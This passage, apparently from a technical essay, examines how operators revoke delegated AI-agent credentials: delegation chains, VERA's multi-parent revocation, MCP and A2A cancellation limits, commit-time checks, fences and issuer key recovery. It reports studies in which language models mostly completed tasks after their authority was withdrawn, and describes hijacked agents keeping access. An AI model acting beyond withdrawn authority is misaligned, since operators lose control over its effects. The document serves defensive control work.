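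Capping a child token's expiry at its parent's does not speed up revocation. Yakung's draft claims that the cap ensures that revoking the parent "effectively expires all descendants" even without a lookup, but revoking a token doesn't change the expiry time written in its children. In the draft's sample tokens, the root lasts 24 hours, and a child that the issuer signs five minutes later expires at the same time as the root. If the operator revoked the root after ten minutes, a verifier with no deny list would accept the child for another 23 hours and 50 minutes.

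Nesting also adds work at renewal. If the orchestrating agent renews its five-minute token after 3 minutes 20 seconds, a helper that joins just before the renewal gets a token that lasts at most 1 minute 40 seconds. In Niyikiza's format, the parent hash ties each child token to one parent token, so helpers need new tokens every time their parent renews. The agents can sign these locally.

| Rule | What the host looks up | What the operator can cancel | When descendants lose access |
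|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor lookup | Every token in the chain | One token and everything below it | When the host receives the list |
| Root grant (Ardur) | One mission | A whole mission | When the host receives the list |
| Nested expiry | Nothing | One agent's next renewal | When that agent's last token expires |

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft, requires an online server to invalidate a revoked token within one second and all its descendants within five, then report how many tokens it cancelled. An offline issuer can't produce such a count. The time limits are requirements rather than measurements.

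### Agents with more than one grantor

So far, every agent has had one parent, but two orchestrating agents might share a testing agent. If one of them withdraws its delegation, the testing agent still has authority from the other. Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s.

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the permissions in System R, an IBM database. The creator of a table could let other users read or change it, and could also let them pass those privileges on. Revoking a grant left permissions as if the grant had never been made. To decide whether a user should keep a privilege, the system in effect traces every chain of grants back to the table's creator. The user keeps the privilege if at least one chain does not pass through the person revoking it, and otherwise loses it.

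The simpler check of whether a user still has another grant fails when grants form a circle. Suppose A, the table's creator, grants a privilege to X at time 10, X grants it to Y at time 20, and Y grants it back to X at time 30. When A revokes its grant, X still has one from Y, and Y still has one from X, so each appears to support the other. Griffiths and Wade solved this with timestamps. After A's revocation, X's earliest remaining grant dates from time 30, so X could not have made a valid grant at time 20. The system removes X's grant to Y, which leaves Y without the privilege, and then removes Y's grant to X.

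In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that this mechanism could take away privileges that a user should keep when grants are repeated, and proved that a corrected version works. Suppose A grants B a privilege at time 5, and B grants it to X at time 10. C grants B the same privilege at time 20, and B grants it to X again at time 30. The original system stores only the earlier of B's two grants to X. If A revokes B's privilege, the system deletes that grant, because B's remaining privilege dates from time 20, after the grant was made. X then loses the privilege even though B's grant at time 30 was valid. Fagin's version stores every grant. Agents that renew their tokens every few minutes repeat their grants often, so a system that records their delegations also needs to store every grant.

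Griffiths and Wade also noticed that a grantor might not want a privilege to survive through somebody else's grant. If A gave X a privilege specifically to pass on to Y, A would expect Y to lose it when A revokes it. They therefore let users label a grant so that it is revoked along with the grant it came from, even if the person who passed it on still has the same privilege from another source. They compared this to the way capabilities work.

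A token with a parent hash behaves like a labelled grant. If the testing agent has a token from each of the two orchestrating agents, it has two separate chains, and revoking one leaves the other intact. But any token the testing agent signed under the revoked chain also fails. If the testing agent's helper has no other token, it must stop until the testing agent signs it a new one under the surviving chain.

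### Matching the cascade to the reason

Operators don't always want a full cascade. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) points out that it can be very disruptive when an employee changes jobs. Revoking the privileges the employee no longer needs also removes every grant the employee made to colleagues, and somebody has to issue them all again. Bertino and colleagues added a revocation that doesn't cascade, and negative authorisations, which block a user's privileges without deleting them, so an administrator can suspend access and restore it later.

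Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, organised such options into a classification with three independent choices, which together give eight kinds of revocation.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named holder loses the grant | Global: those it authorised lose theirs too |
| Dominance | Weak: the holder keeps grants from others | Strong: the revoker also overrides grants from others who depend on the revoker |
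| Resilience | Delete: somebody can grant the permission again | Negative: a standing refusal overrides later grants |

When the website job ends early, the operator needs a weak, global deletion, which cancels the job's grants but leaves the testing agent free to work on billing. If the coding agent is hijacked, the operator needs a strong, global and negative revocation, so that nobody can restore the agent's access by accident. Adding a token's identifier to a deny list works as a deletion, because the agent can return with a new token. Adding the agent's public key works as a negative revocation for as long as the agent keeps that key.

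Local revocation, which invalidates one token but not those delegated from it, is difficult with offline chains. For example, an operator may replace the orchestrating agent with a newer version but want its helpers to continue. The helpers' tokens contain the old agent's signature, so a host that checks every ancestor token against the revocation list will refuse them once the old agent's token is listed. The new agent has to sign replacement tokens for the helpers before the operator revokes the old agent's token.

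Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, found cases where the 2001 definitions give different results depending on the order of events. Suppose A has authorised both B and C, and B is about to authorise C as well when A decides to make a strong, global deletion of B's rights. If A acts first, C is unaffected, but if B acts first, C loses its access, including the authority A gave it directly. Such races are likely with agents, because they delegate within seconds and revocations reach different verifiers at different times. Looking up revocations along the presented chain avoids this problem, because C can still present the token it got directly from A.

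Cramer and Casini record a strong revocation as a refusal that stops applying when the revoker loses the right to make it. They do this because if A let C make strong revocations and C deleted B's access without good reason, B's access would stay deleted even after A took that power away from C. An operator who lets orchestrating agents revoke other agents' tokens should similarly record who made each revocation, so that those made by a hijacked agent can be reversed.

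### VERA's definition of who loses authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, an August preprint, apply the older idea to agents that work for several organisations. They draw each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from parent to child. For a graph G, reach(G) is the set of agents that somebody can reach by following edges from a trusted root. If the operator removes an edge e, the agents that should lose authority are

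T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "except". These are the agents reachable before the removal but not after it. An agent belongs to this set exactly when every path to it from a root uses the removed edge. If some path avoids the edge, the agent is still reachable without it, and if no path does, removing the edge cuts the agent off. This is close to the 1976 test, although Griffiths and Wade looked for paths around a person and VERA looks for paths around a single delegation. A program can find the set by searching the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it.

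Consider a company with two orchestrating agents that share a testing agent. The coding agent also uses a translation agent that another company runs. The paths from the issuer are:

- Issuer → website orchestrator → coding agent → translation agent
- Issuer → website orchestrator → testing agent → report agent
- Issuer → billing orchestrator → testing agent → report agent

Suppose the website orchestrator stops using the testing agent and withdraws its delegation. The testing agent and the report agent are both still reachable through the billing orchestrator, so neither should lose authority. Subtree revocation, which cancels the child and everything below it, would stop both agents and interrupt the billing work. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. Subtree revocation is exact when every agent has only one parent, so it seems natural to designers who think of delegation as a tree.

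Suppose the operator removes the website orchestrator's delegation to the coding agent. The coding agent and the translation agent should both lose authority, because neither has another delegation path. If the company's revocation system covers only agents in its own records, it stops the coding agent but misses the translation agent at the other company. This under-revocation leaves the translation agent with access it should have lost.

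Finally, suppose both orchestrating agents revoke their delegations to the testing agent at the same time, and separate servers handle the two requests. Each server checks the original graph, finds that the testing agent has another parent, and reports that no agent loses authority. The combined result lists no agents either, even though no delegation path remains to the testing agent or the report agent. The servers must either remove both edges before searching or handle the requests in order, starting the second search from the graph as updated by the first request.

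Liu and colleagues tested this last mistake on 39,991 sets of two to four delegations in random graphs. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, with an average of 0.24 missed agents and a maximum of five. They chose sets of delegations that led to a shared agent, so the percentage doesn't show how often the mistake would happen in practice. The mistake is most likely during an emergency, when an operator withdraws many delegations at once.

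A host that checks complete chains can avoid all three errors without calculating this set. In the first case, the testing agent presents its billing chain. In the second, any host with the deny list refuses the translation agent because the coding agent's revoked token is in its chain, whichever company runs it. In the third, both of the testing agent's chains fail. VERA's calculation is more useful where a system keeps a register of active agents and must determine which to remove. It can also show an operator which other jobs a revocation would stop.

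### Checking the result without the whole graph

VERA lets another organisation check the result from signed evidence, without holding the entire graph. The evidence divides all agents into those that keep their authority and those that lose it. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence includes one complete path of unrevoked delegations. For each agent that loses it, the evidence must show that any remaining delegations to that agent come only from agents that are also losing their authority.

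Someone preparing the evidence could leave out a delegation, such as the billing orchestrator's, to make the testing agent appear cut off. To prevent this, the organisation that runs each agent signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the participating organisations sign a list of all reachable agents. The verifier checks the evidence when a revocation arrives, rather than on every call. In a test with 2,000 agents, this check took about 464 milliseconds.

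These lists require much of the coordination that offline delegation avoids. An agent can use its own machine to sign a token for a helper, but under VERA the delegation isn't valid until the helper's organisation has added it to a signed list. The list of all agents also has to stay current. Ancestor lookup can invalidate tokens the issuer never saw, whereas under VERA somebody has to record every delegation first.

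### What the replay study found

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent programs. This produced 500 recorded runs, or traces, with 2,000 signed delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. In eight, agents from different organisations shared a helper.

They then withdrew delegations from the recorded graphs. In all 320 cases where the agent that lost a delegation had another valid parent, VERA preserved the agent's authority and subtree revocation removed it. Across 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation, subtree revocation gave the correct set of agents in 35.7% of cases. Revocation limited to one organisation was correct in 49.0%, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct set crossed an organisational boundary.

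The 320 out of 320 result shows that the software calculates its target correctly, but this follows from the definition, since VERA preserves any agent that still has a path. The repeated runs were deterministic, so only about 16 of the 320 cases are distinct. The finding that agents often share helpers is more informative, although it comes from workflows the researchers set up themselves.

Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one parent. They could test subtree revocation only on the 18 graphs without loops, where it gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the edges. But the graphs came from program code, which shows how work can pass between steps, not who actually gives authority to whom. They suggest that shared helpers are common but don't show how often a real revocation would go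 wrong.

### When one surviving parent is not enough

Under VERA, an agent stays authorised as long as it has at least one valid parent. That suits a shared testing agent, but not an agent that may pay invoices only while both the finance and purchasing departments approve. If finance withdraws, the agent should stop, but VERA's formula would keep it active because purchasing is still a valid parent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rules requiring all parents, or a minimum number of them, need a different formula.

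When one parent's delegation is withdrawn, an agent should keep a permission only if a surviving parent also granted it. If the website orchestrator let the testing agent write to the website and the billing orchestrator let it only read invoices, withdrawing the first delegation should end the website access. An operator has to trace the delegation graph separately for each permission. Chains keep the permissions separate automatically, because the testing agent's billing token never allowed it to write to the website.

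Preserving alternative paths is dangerous when the agent itself is compromised. If an attacker controls the testing agent, removing only the website orchestrator's delegation leaves the attacker with access through billing. An attacker who expects a revocation could also persuade a second orchestrator to delegate to the hijacked agent in advance. In these cases the operator needs to refuse the agent's key, and Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent is the right response to a stolen key.

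VERA also doesn't solve the problem of delivering revocations to verifiers. Its answer is exact only for the delegations and revocations that the verifier has seen, so a host that hasn't received the 09:10 revocation will calculate the wrong set. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for v × (L + δ) calls after a revocation, where v is the agent's call rate, L the token lifetime and δ the delay in delivering the revocation. L and δ are added because the revocation may take δ to reach whoever signs the tokens, and a token signed just before it arrives lasts for its full lifetime. An agent that makes ten calls a second with five-minute tokens and a 15-second delay could make 3,150 more calls.

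## Task cancellation and work already under way

Expiry, heartbeats and deny lists take effect when an agent presents a token. They don't stop an action that a service accepted while the token was valid.

Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent, whose token is valid from 09:07 to 09:12. At 09:08 the agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier $4,000 at 09:30. The service checks the delegation chain and the proof of possession, adds the payment to a queue and replies that it has accepted the request. At 09:10 the operator revokes the token. The service has the new deny list by 09:10:15 and would refuse any further request from the agent. At 09:30 a worker, a background program that processes the queue, reads the payment record and sends the money using the service's own bank login. The worker does not check the token, so the supplier gets $4,000 twenty minutes after the revocation.

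Every check in this example worked correctly. The service authorised the payment at 09:08 and carried it out at 09:30, and nothing in between depended on the token. A token valid for only 30 seconds would have led to the same payment. Any bound on exposure must therefore include the time that accepted work takes to complete.

Authority can outlast a token in other places besides queues. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint from September 2026, also lists scheduled jobs, automatic retries, reservations and webhooks (calls that one service makes to another when an event occurs). A scheduled job can do more damage than a queued payment because it may run every night until somebody finds it.

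### What cancellation promises in MCP and A2A

The operator could also try to cancel the task itself. Two open protocols define how to do this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company.

An MCP server can turn a slow tool call into a task. It returns a task identifier instead of a result, and the client (the program that made the call) uses the identifier to ask for progress. The July 2026 revision of MCP moved tasks out of the core protocol into an extension, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP. A client cancels a task by sending a request that the server must acknowledge. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the text of the extension, calls cancellation "cooperative" and says a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may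 still be running after the acknowledgement, and it may finish normally.

The extension also lets the client delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That is harmless for an unwanted search, but an operator dealing with a hijacked agent should save the task's identifier and keep checking the task's status, because otherwise nobody may find out whether the payment went through.

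For ordinary MCP requests, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) states that a server "should" stop processing when notified of a cancellation, but may ignore the notice if the request can't be cancelled. Over HTTP, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation. This rule doesn't apply to tasks, because the original request ended when the server returned the task identifier. An operator who kills the purchasing agent's program therefore cancels its open requests but leaves its tasks running. Each task also has a time to live, after which the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but the extension doesn't require the server to stop the work.

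Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, too, the server "will attempt to cancel the task, but success is not guaranteed". The server returns the task's updated state, which is more informative than MCP's empty acknowledgement, or an error if the task has already ended. But *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the version frozen in March 2026, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client can see that a task's state is "canceled" but not which tools the other agent called first, so a payment could still be waiting in a third company's queue.

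A server may be unable to recall an instruction that it has already sent to a bank, so its acknowledgement of a cancellation request doesn't prove that the work has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks in July 2026 and found that cancelled work can still take effect.

### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

The payment service could prevent the late payment by having the worker check the agent's authority just before sending the money. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a July preprint, calls this commit-time authorization. The commitment point is the last moment when the system can withhold an effect. In the example, it comes when the worker sends its instruction to the bank.

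The check and the effect have to form one indivisible step. If the worker checked at 09:29:58 and a revocation arrived at 09:29:59, the worker would still pay at 09:30:00. The service can prevent this by locking its revocation data from the check until the worker has sent the payment instruction.

Santos-Grueiro requires five things to hold at that moment. For the payment, they are:

- The approval is still in force.
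- The facts it relied on, such as the invoice total, haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The payment is exactly the one that somebody approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the job that it belongs to.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose the finance department approves version 7 of an invoice, and the supplier then issues version 8 with a higher total. Finance approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval, leaving the first one in force. A worker might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval is for the current version. Both checks pass, although the only approval in force is for version 7. Santos-Grueiro describes the same error with a support ticket and prevents it by requiring every piece of evidence to identify the approval it belongs to.

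Short-lived tokens make the second check harder. By 09:30 the purchasing agent's token would have expired even if nobody had revoked it, and the agent's proof of possession would be too old. A worker that repeated the 09:08 check would therefore refuse every payment that had waited more than a few minutes.

The service can require a fresh token shortly before it commits a queued payment. The operator can then stop queued payments as well as new requests by refusing to renew the agent's token, but the agent has to be online shortly before each payment is committed.

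Alternatively, the service can store the identifiers of the whole delegation chain with the payment and look them up on the deny list at 09:30. This works while the agent is offline, but not if the issuer drops entries once their tokens expire. The issuer would drop the purchasing agent's entry soon after 09:12, so at 09:30 the worker would find no match and send the money. Either the issuer has to keep the entry until all the work accepted under that token has finished, or the service has to search its queue for affected payments whenever a new list arrives.

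Santos-Grueiro proposes a third method for cases where different organisations control the approval and the effect. The approval service issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step as the payment. Somebody has to contact the approval service shortly before each payment. If the operator revokes the approval after the approval service has issued a reservation, the payment may still go through until the reservation expires.

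Santos-Grueiro tested coding agents that were asked to fix a bug, run the tests and publish the result. After the agents had prepared their work, he withdrew their approval to publish to the live site without notice. A publishing service that checked only whether the files had changed let all twelve unauthorised releases through. A service that checked the approval at commitment blocked all twelve. In eleven of those cases, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions allowed as a fallback.

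In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks in which their authority changed partway through. Promptly notifying the models of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised effects with three of them and fewer with the other two. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. Their instructions stated the authorisation rule, so they had been told they needed permission. Notifying agents is useful, but the service still has to check authorisation itself. This check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

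These checks address more than revocation. Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting the approved script.

### Root-scoped quiescence

A check at commitment protects only one service, but a job may have work in progress at a dozen. An operator who revokes the root grant for the whole job needs to know when all of that work has lost its authority. Zhu and Wang aim for a state they call root-scoped authorization quiescence, in which no listed service can accept another effect under the revoked root, and there is a record of every outstanding effect accepted earlier.

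Every root grant has a numbered version, called an epoch. The process starts with a cut, a single permanent database entry in which the issuer retires the current epoch and freezes two lists, one of the services the job could reach and one of the messages travelling between them. From then on, the issuer grants no new authority under the old epoch. The cut doesn't stop the queued payment, which already has its authority.

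Each service on the list then installs a fence. After that, it refuses every effect that depends on the old epoch, including effects from work it had already accepted. If the payment service installs its fence at 09:10:15 and applies it when the worker is about to pay, the worker can't send the $4,000 at 09:30. The service signs a receipt for any effect committed before the fence. Each service only has to order its own events, so the services don't need to agree on the time.

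Messages in transit need separate treatment. Suppose the payment service passes foreign payments to a currency broker. The payment service could truthfully report that its queue is empty just after sending a payment, and the broker could truthfully report that it has no payments just before receiving it. Both reports would miss the payment. Zhu and Wang therefore give every such handoff a unique identifier and require exactly one final outcome: the receiving service accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires. Let T be the set of handoffs that the cut froze, S the set that the services report sending, and A the set with a final outcome. The accounts balance only if

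S = T = A.

The sets have to match identifier by identifier. If the services compared only totals, one lost message and one duplicate could cancel each other out.

A verifier combines the signed reports from all the services and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that every fence is in place, every handoff has a final outcome, and every earlier effect is accounted for.
- **Not-Quiescent** means that the evidence shows something still active, such as a message that nobody has acknowledged.
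- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing or contradictory. A bank that offers neither a fence nor any way to check on a payment leads to this verdict.

Waiting never turns either of the other verdicts into Quiescent. Work that also has authority from a different, valid root can continue once it has formally switched to that root.

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never declares a root quiescent too early, but they don't prove that effects stop promptly. If a ship has lost its satellite link, its systems don't receive the cut and continue to accept work under the old epoch. Meanwhile, the operator sees Indeterminate instead of a false assurance that the work has stopped.

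The position of the fence also affects when a payment counts as committed. Zhu and Wang define commitment as the point after which an effect needs no further authorisation, so if the worker doesn't check anything at 09:30, the payment was already committed at 09:08. The service can then issue a receipt for it, and the operator may see Quiescent at 09:15 even though the money hasn't left yet. The operator therefore has to read the receipts to find out which effects are still to come.

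The proof relies on every delegation passing through the issuer, so it doesn't cover tokens that agents sign offline. A service can still enforce a fence against these tokens because it can identify the root from the delegation chain.

### What the tests can show

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 test cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker program scheduled an effect. The test then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before trying to carry out the effect anyway.

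| Measures in place | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The service also refused the late effect in one case where the system had restarted after the fence, and in another where a program was working from records older than the cut. The remaining ten cases mostly tested the bookkeeping. For example, the two with missing evidence ended as Indeterminate. All 17 outcomes matched the ones Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected 44 records they had falsified.

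Even two runs are enough to show that an acknowledged cancellation doesn't guarantee a stop, because a single effect accepted after the acknowledgement proves it. The comparison also shows that the fence made the difference, since the worker behaved the same way in every run and the effect was refused only in runs with a fence.

The refusals are weaker evidence, because they show only that the program followed its rules in a few chosen situations. Any broader claim depends on the proof and its assumptions. The test "effects" were harmless entries in a local file, and no bank, cloud provider or real MCP or A2A server took part, so the result of 17 out of 17 doesn't measure how often real shutdowns would succeed. It also doesn't show whether real services would offer the fences and receipts that the method needs. That uncertainty is probably the main obstacle to using it.

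### Stopping, undoing and compensating

Stopping an agent prevents further effects but leaves earlier ones in place until somebody restores the previous state. The repository host can undo the coding agent's writes because it keeps older versions of every file, but by then a visitor may have read the altered page or downloaded a harmful file from it.

Many effects can't be undone but can be offset by a new action, which is called compensation. If the supplier has already received the $4,000, the company can ask for a refund. The original payment still took place, and the supplier may refuse or may have gone out of business. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate piece of work with its own authorisation, so in an emergency, an agent that has just lost its authority can't compensate for its own actions. The operator needs another agent or a person with permission to request refunds,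 and that permission must not depend on the root the operator has just revoked.

Some actions can be prevented but not undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential document, recover data that an agent deleted without a backup, or restore a batch of chemicals that a physical process has already ruined. Santos-Grueiro notes that the method's guarantee does not cover information that an agent has already disclosed, and that a system has to control disclosure at the point where the information is sent.

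For these actions, a deliberate delay before commitment gives the operator time to intervene. Suppose an agent requests an action at time a and the service holds it for a time H, then checks the agent's authority and commits. The operator notices the problem and revokes the authority D after the request, and the revocation takes up to W to reach the service. The check catches the revocation if

a + H ≥ a + D + W, or H ≥ D + W.

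If the operator needs five minutes to react and the deny list takes 15 seconds to arrive, the service must hold the action for at least 5 minutes 15 seconds. The queued payment was delayed for 22 minutes, which was more than enough, but the worker didn't check anything when the delay ended. A delay also gives no protection if an attacker can block the deny list and the service fails open.

For irreversible actions that can't wait five minutes, a service can check directly with the issuer when it commits the action, and refuse to act if it gets no answer. An air-gapped plant can't do this, so its operators have to decide in advance which irreversible actions an agent may take without on-site human approval.

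## Key rotation and recovery from a compromised issuer

Every method so far depends on an honest issuer. If a thief breaks into the company's authorization server and copies the private key that signs root tokens, the thief can sign root tokens that the repository host will accept until the operator gets every verifier to remove the company's trust anchor.

Removing the anchor revokes tokens in bulk. All the company's delegation chains then fail at the first step, so the operator doesn't need to know which tokens the thief signed. But honest agents also lose access until they receive tokens signed with another key that the host trusts.

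Niyikiza recommends this response to a stolen issuer key, and advises letting verifiers store several anchors at once so that operators can replace one without interruption. The draft leaves each deployment to decide how to format and deliver notice of the change, and how verifiers update their anchors. Agent developers can borrow methods for this from web login services, the domain name system and software updaters, whose operators have been replacing keys for years.

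### Planned rotation

Key rotation is the replacement of one signing key with another. Verifiers usually download a list of the issuer's current public keys and cache it, which means they store a copy and reuse it for a while. Let C be the longest time a verifier may use a cached key and L the longest token lifetime. The issuer can then rotate its key without refusing anybody:

1. At time t, the issuer adds the new public key to its list but keeps signing with the old key.
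2. At t + C, every verifier has the new key, and the issuer starts signing with it.
3. At t + C + L, plus clock skew, the last token signed with the old key has expired. The issuer removes the old key from the list.
4. By t + 2C + L, plus the same skew, every verifier has dropped the old key.

If verifiers cache keys for 24 hours and tokens last one hour, an issuer that publishes its new key at 09:00 on Monday can start signing with it at 09:00 on Tuesday and withdraw the old key just after 10:00 that day. The last cached copy of the old key expires on Wednesday morning. Auth0's *Tenant Signing Key Rotation*, a login service's advice to its customers, similarly recommends waiting at least 24 hours before revoking the old key, and longer if some tokens have long lifetimes.

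The root key of DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's address records, takes far longer to replace. Its verifiers are resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, and many different organisations run them. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared on 11 January 2025 and began signing on 11 October 2026. In July 2026, 18 months after the key appeared, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the address system, put adoption at more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, describes the switch as completed on schedule, although ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, two years after the new one appeared.

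### Emergency rotation and cached keys

An issuer whose key has been stolen can't wait for old tokens to expire, because tokens signed by the thief would keep working. Auth0 offers a separate emergency option that switches signing to a new key and immediately removes the old one from the published list. Legitimate agents also lose access and need new tokens.

Removing a key from the published list doesn't remove it from verifiers' caches. In *Signing key rollover in the Microsoft identity platform*, Microsoft advises services to refresh their cached keys every hour and keep each key for up to 24 hours, so that a failed download doesn't interrupt work. A service should also refresh when it receives a token signed with an unknown key, at most once every five minutes, so a new key can reach a busy service within minutes. A token signed with a withdrawn key doesn't trigger this extra refresh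 if the key is still cached, and the service keeps accepting such tokens until the key leaves its cache.

Suppose the host refreshes its keys at 09:00, the company withdraws the stolen key at 09:10, and the host downloads a list without that key at 10:00. In Microsoft's sample procedure, each refresh adds new keys and gives every listed key another 24 hours, but doesn't delete the missing ones. A host that follows this procedure would therefore accept the thief's tokens until 09:00 the next day, almost 24 hours after the withdrawal. If it replaced its whole list at each refresh, it would stop at 10:00, after 50 minutes. Microsoft presents the procedure only as a rough guide and recommends its own software libraries. A thief who can block the download can lengthen either period, as with a withheld deny list.

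A standby key shortens the interruption for honest agents. The issuer creates it in advance, distributes the public half to verifiers, and keeps the private half offline on separate equipment. If the active key is stolen, the issuer can sign with the standby key immediately because verifiers already trust it. IANA planned a standby period of nearly two years for the new DNSSEC root key.

Verifiers should sometimes wait before trusting a new key. According to ICANN, DNS resolvers have to observe a new root key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. Without that delay, somebody who stole the old key could announce a new one and keep access after the owner removed the old key. The wait gives the owner time to notice and object. It also rules out automatic replacement within hours, which is another reason to have a standby key in place before it's needed.

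### Why short token lifetimes don't stop the thief

A five-minute token lifetime limits the damage from a stolen agent key because the thief needs the agent's parent to sign the next token. But a thief with the issuer's key can keep signing new root tokens alone, so the exposure lasts until the host removes the issuer's trust anchor, however short the token lifetime is. Theft of a parent's heartbeat key causes the same problem, but only for that parent's descendants.

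The other checks don't help either. The thief writes their own public key into the token, so they can supply a valid proof of possession. The rule that a token can't permit more than its parent doesn't limit a root token, which has no parent. A deny list blocks only the tokens somebody has found, and the thief can easily create more.

### Backdated tokens

The operator may want to keep accepting tokens that the company issued before the theft. Issue times can't reliably identify those tokens, because the thief of the issuer's key can backdate new ones, just as the thief of an agent's key can. If the operator refuses only tokens from the stolen key dated after 08:00, the thief can sign one at 11:00 and date it 07:59.

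How much backdating matters depends on the cap on token lifetime. If the host refuses any token with a total lifetime over five minutes, a token dated 07:59 expires by 08:04, so backdating is useless at 11:00. But by then every legitimate token from before 08:00 has also expired, so the rule preserves none of them. If tokens may last 24 hours, the rule preserves legitimate tokens until 08:00 the next day, but the thief's backdated tokens also work until then. In effect, the rule leaves the stolen key usable for one token lifetime after the theft. It also requires the operator to know when the theft happened.

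An independent record of issuance removes this weakness. If another system stored a hash of every root token as the company issued it, the operator could send the host a signed list of the hashes recorded before 08:00. The host would accept an old token only if its hash was on the list. With a thousand agents renewing every few minutes and 1,500 tokens live, the list would take 48 kilobytes at 32 bytes per hash. Each hash has to cover the token's whole contents, because a thief can copy a genuine token's identifier and dates into a forged one. The record also has to be out of reach of anyone who controls the issuer's server.

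A transparency log is a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. When a token is logged, the log returns a signed receipt that travels with the token, and the host checks the receipt using the log's public key. A thief with the company's signing key could still log a forged token and get a receipt, but the company could find the forgery by comparing the log with its own records. The log's timestamp would also expose a false issue date. After the company detects the theft, somebody still has to remove the stolen key.

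### Making the issuer's authority expire

Expiry can limit the damage from a stolen issuer key if the issuer's own authority also expires. The company keeps a root key on a computer with no network connection and gives verifiers the public half as their trust anchor. Once a week, staff use the root key to certify a new signing key for the authorization server. The certificate lasts slightly more than a week and is sent with every token, so the host can check it without downloading anything.

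A thief who copies the server's key can sign valid tokens only until that key's certificate expires. Backdating a token doesn't help because the host checks whether the certificate is valid now. If S is the certificate's lifetime, the exposure window is at most S plus clock skew, even at an air-gapped plant that is never notified of the theft. The Update Framework includes this among its design principles: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

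Niyikiza doesn't describe this arrangement, but the draft's token format appears to allow it. The offline key would sign a one-week root token for the authorization server, which would derive the agents' tokens from it. The draft's checks would prevent any agent's token from outlasting the week. They would also stop a thief with the server's key from granting permissions missing from the root token, so the company could leave out permissions it rarely needs.

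The certificate lifetime S involves the same trade-off as a token's lifetime. With a one-day certificate, staff have to use the offline key every day, and if they miss a day, all the company's agents stop. Staff must certify the next signing key at least one token lifetime before the current certificate expires, or the last tokens issued under it will stop working early. The method fails if the thief still has access to the server when staff certify its next key.

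### Thresholds, revocation keys and emergency secrets

Someone could still steal or misuse a single offline root key. Under a threshold rule, verifiers accept a root message only if several people, such as three out of five, have signed it with separate keys. If a thief had a 5% chance of stealing each key independently, the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.12%. The company could also lose two keys and still sign. Storing all five keys in one building or on one system would remove most of the benefit, because the risks to each key would no longer be independent.

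A company can use separate keys for issuing and revoking. A revocation-only key can remove a trust anchor but can't add one or sign tokens. Someone who stole it could stop every agent in the company but wouldn't gain access to anything. The company can therefore make that key easier to reach than the root keys, perhaps by giving it to the staff on duty at night. Verifiers can also safely accept a key's removal when the message is signed with that same key, because the key is no longer trustworthy whether the owner or a thief signed the message. They must not accept a replacement key on the stolen key's signature alone.

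*DCP v2.0 Emergency Revocation*, code from the Digital Citizenship Protocol project for identifying AI agents, uses a simpler method that needs no signing key. The program generates a random 32-byte secret and its SHA-256 hash. The owner keeps the secret offline, and the gateway that checks the agent's requests has the hash. In an emergency, the owner sends the secret in an unsigned message, and the gateway hashes it and compares the result with the hash it already has.

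The code revokes one agent, but a verifier could store a similar hash next to each trust anchor. Anyone who knew the secret behind the hash could then remove the anchor, even after a thief had taken every signing key. At the air-gapped plant, a technician could type in the secret's 64 characters. Someone who intercepted the secret could only repeat the removal, provided the company used a different secret for each anchor. The secret can only be used to remove an anchor, so the company still needs root keys to establish which key the verifier should trust next.

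### How The Update Framework replaces keys

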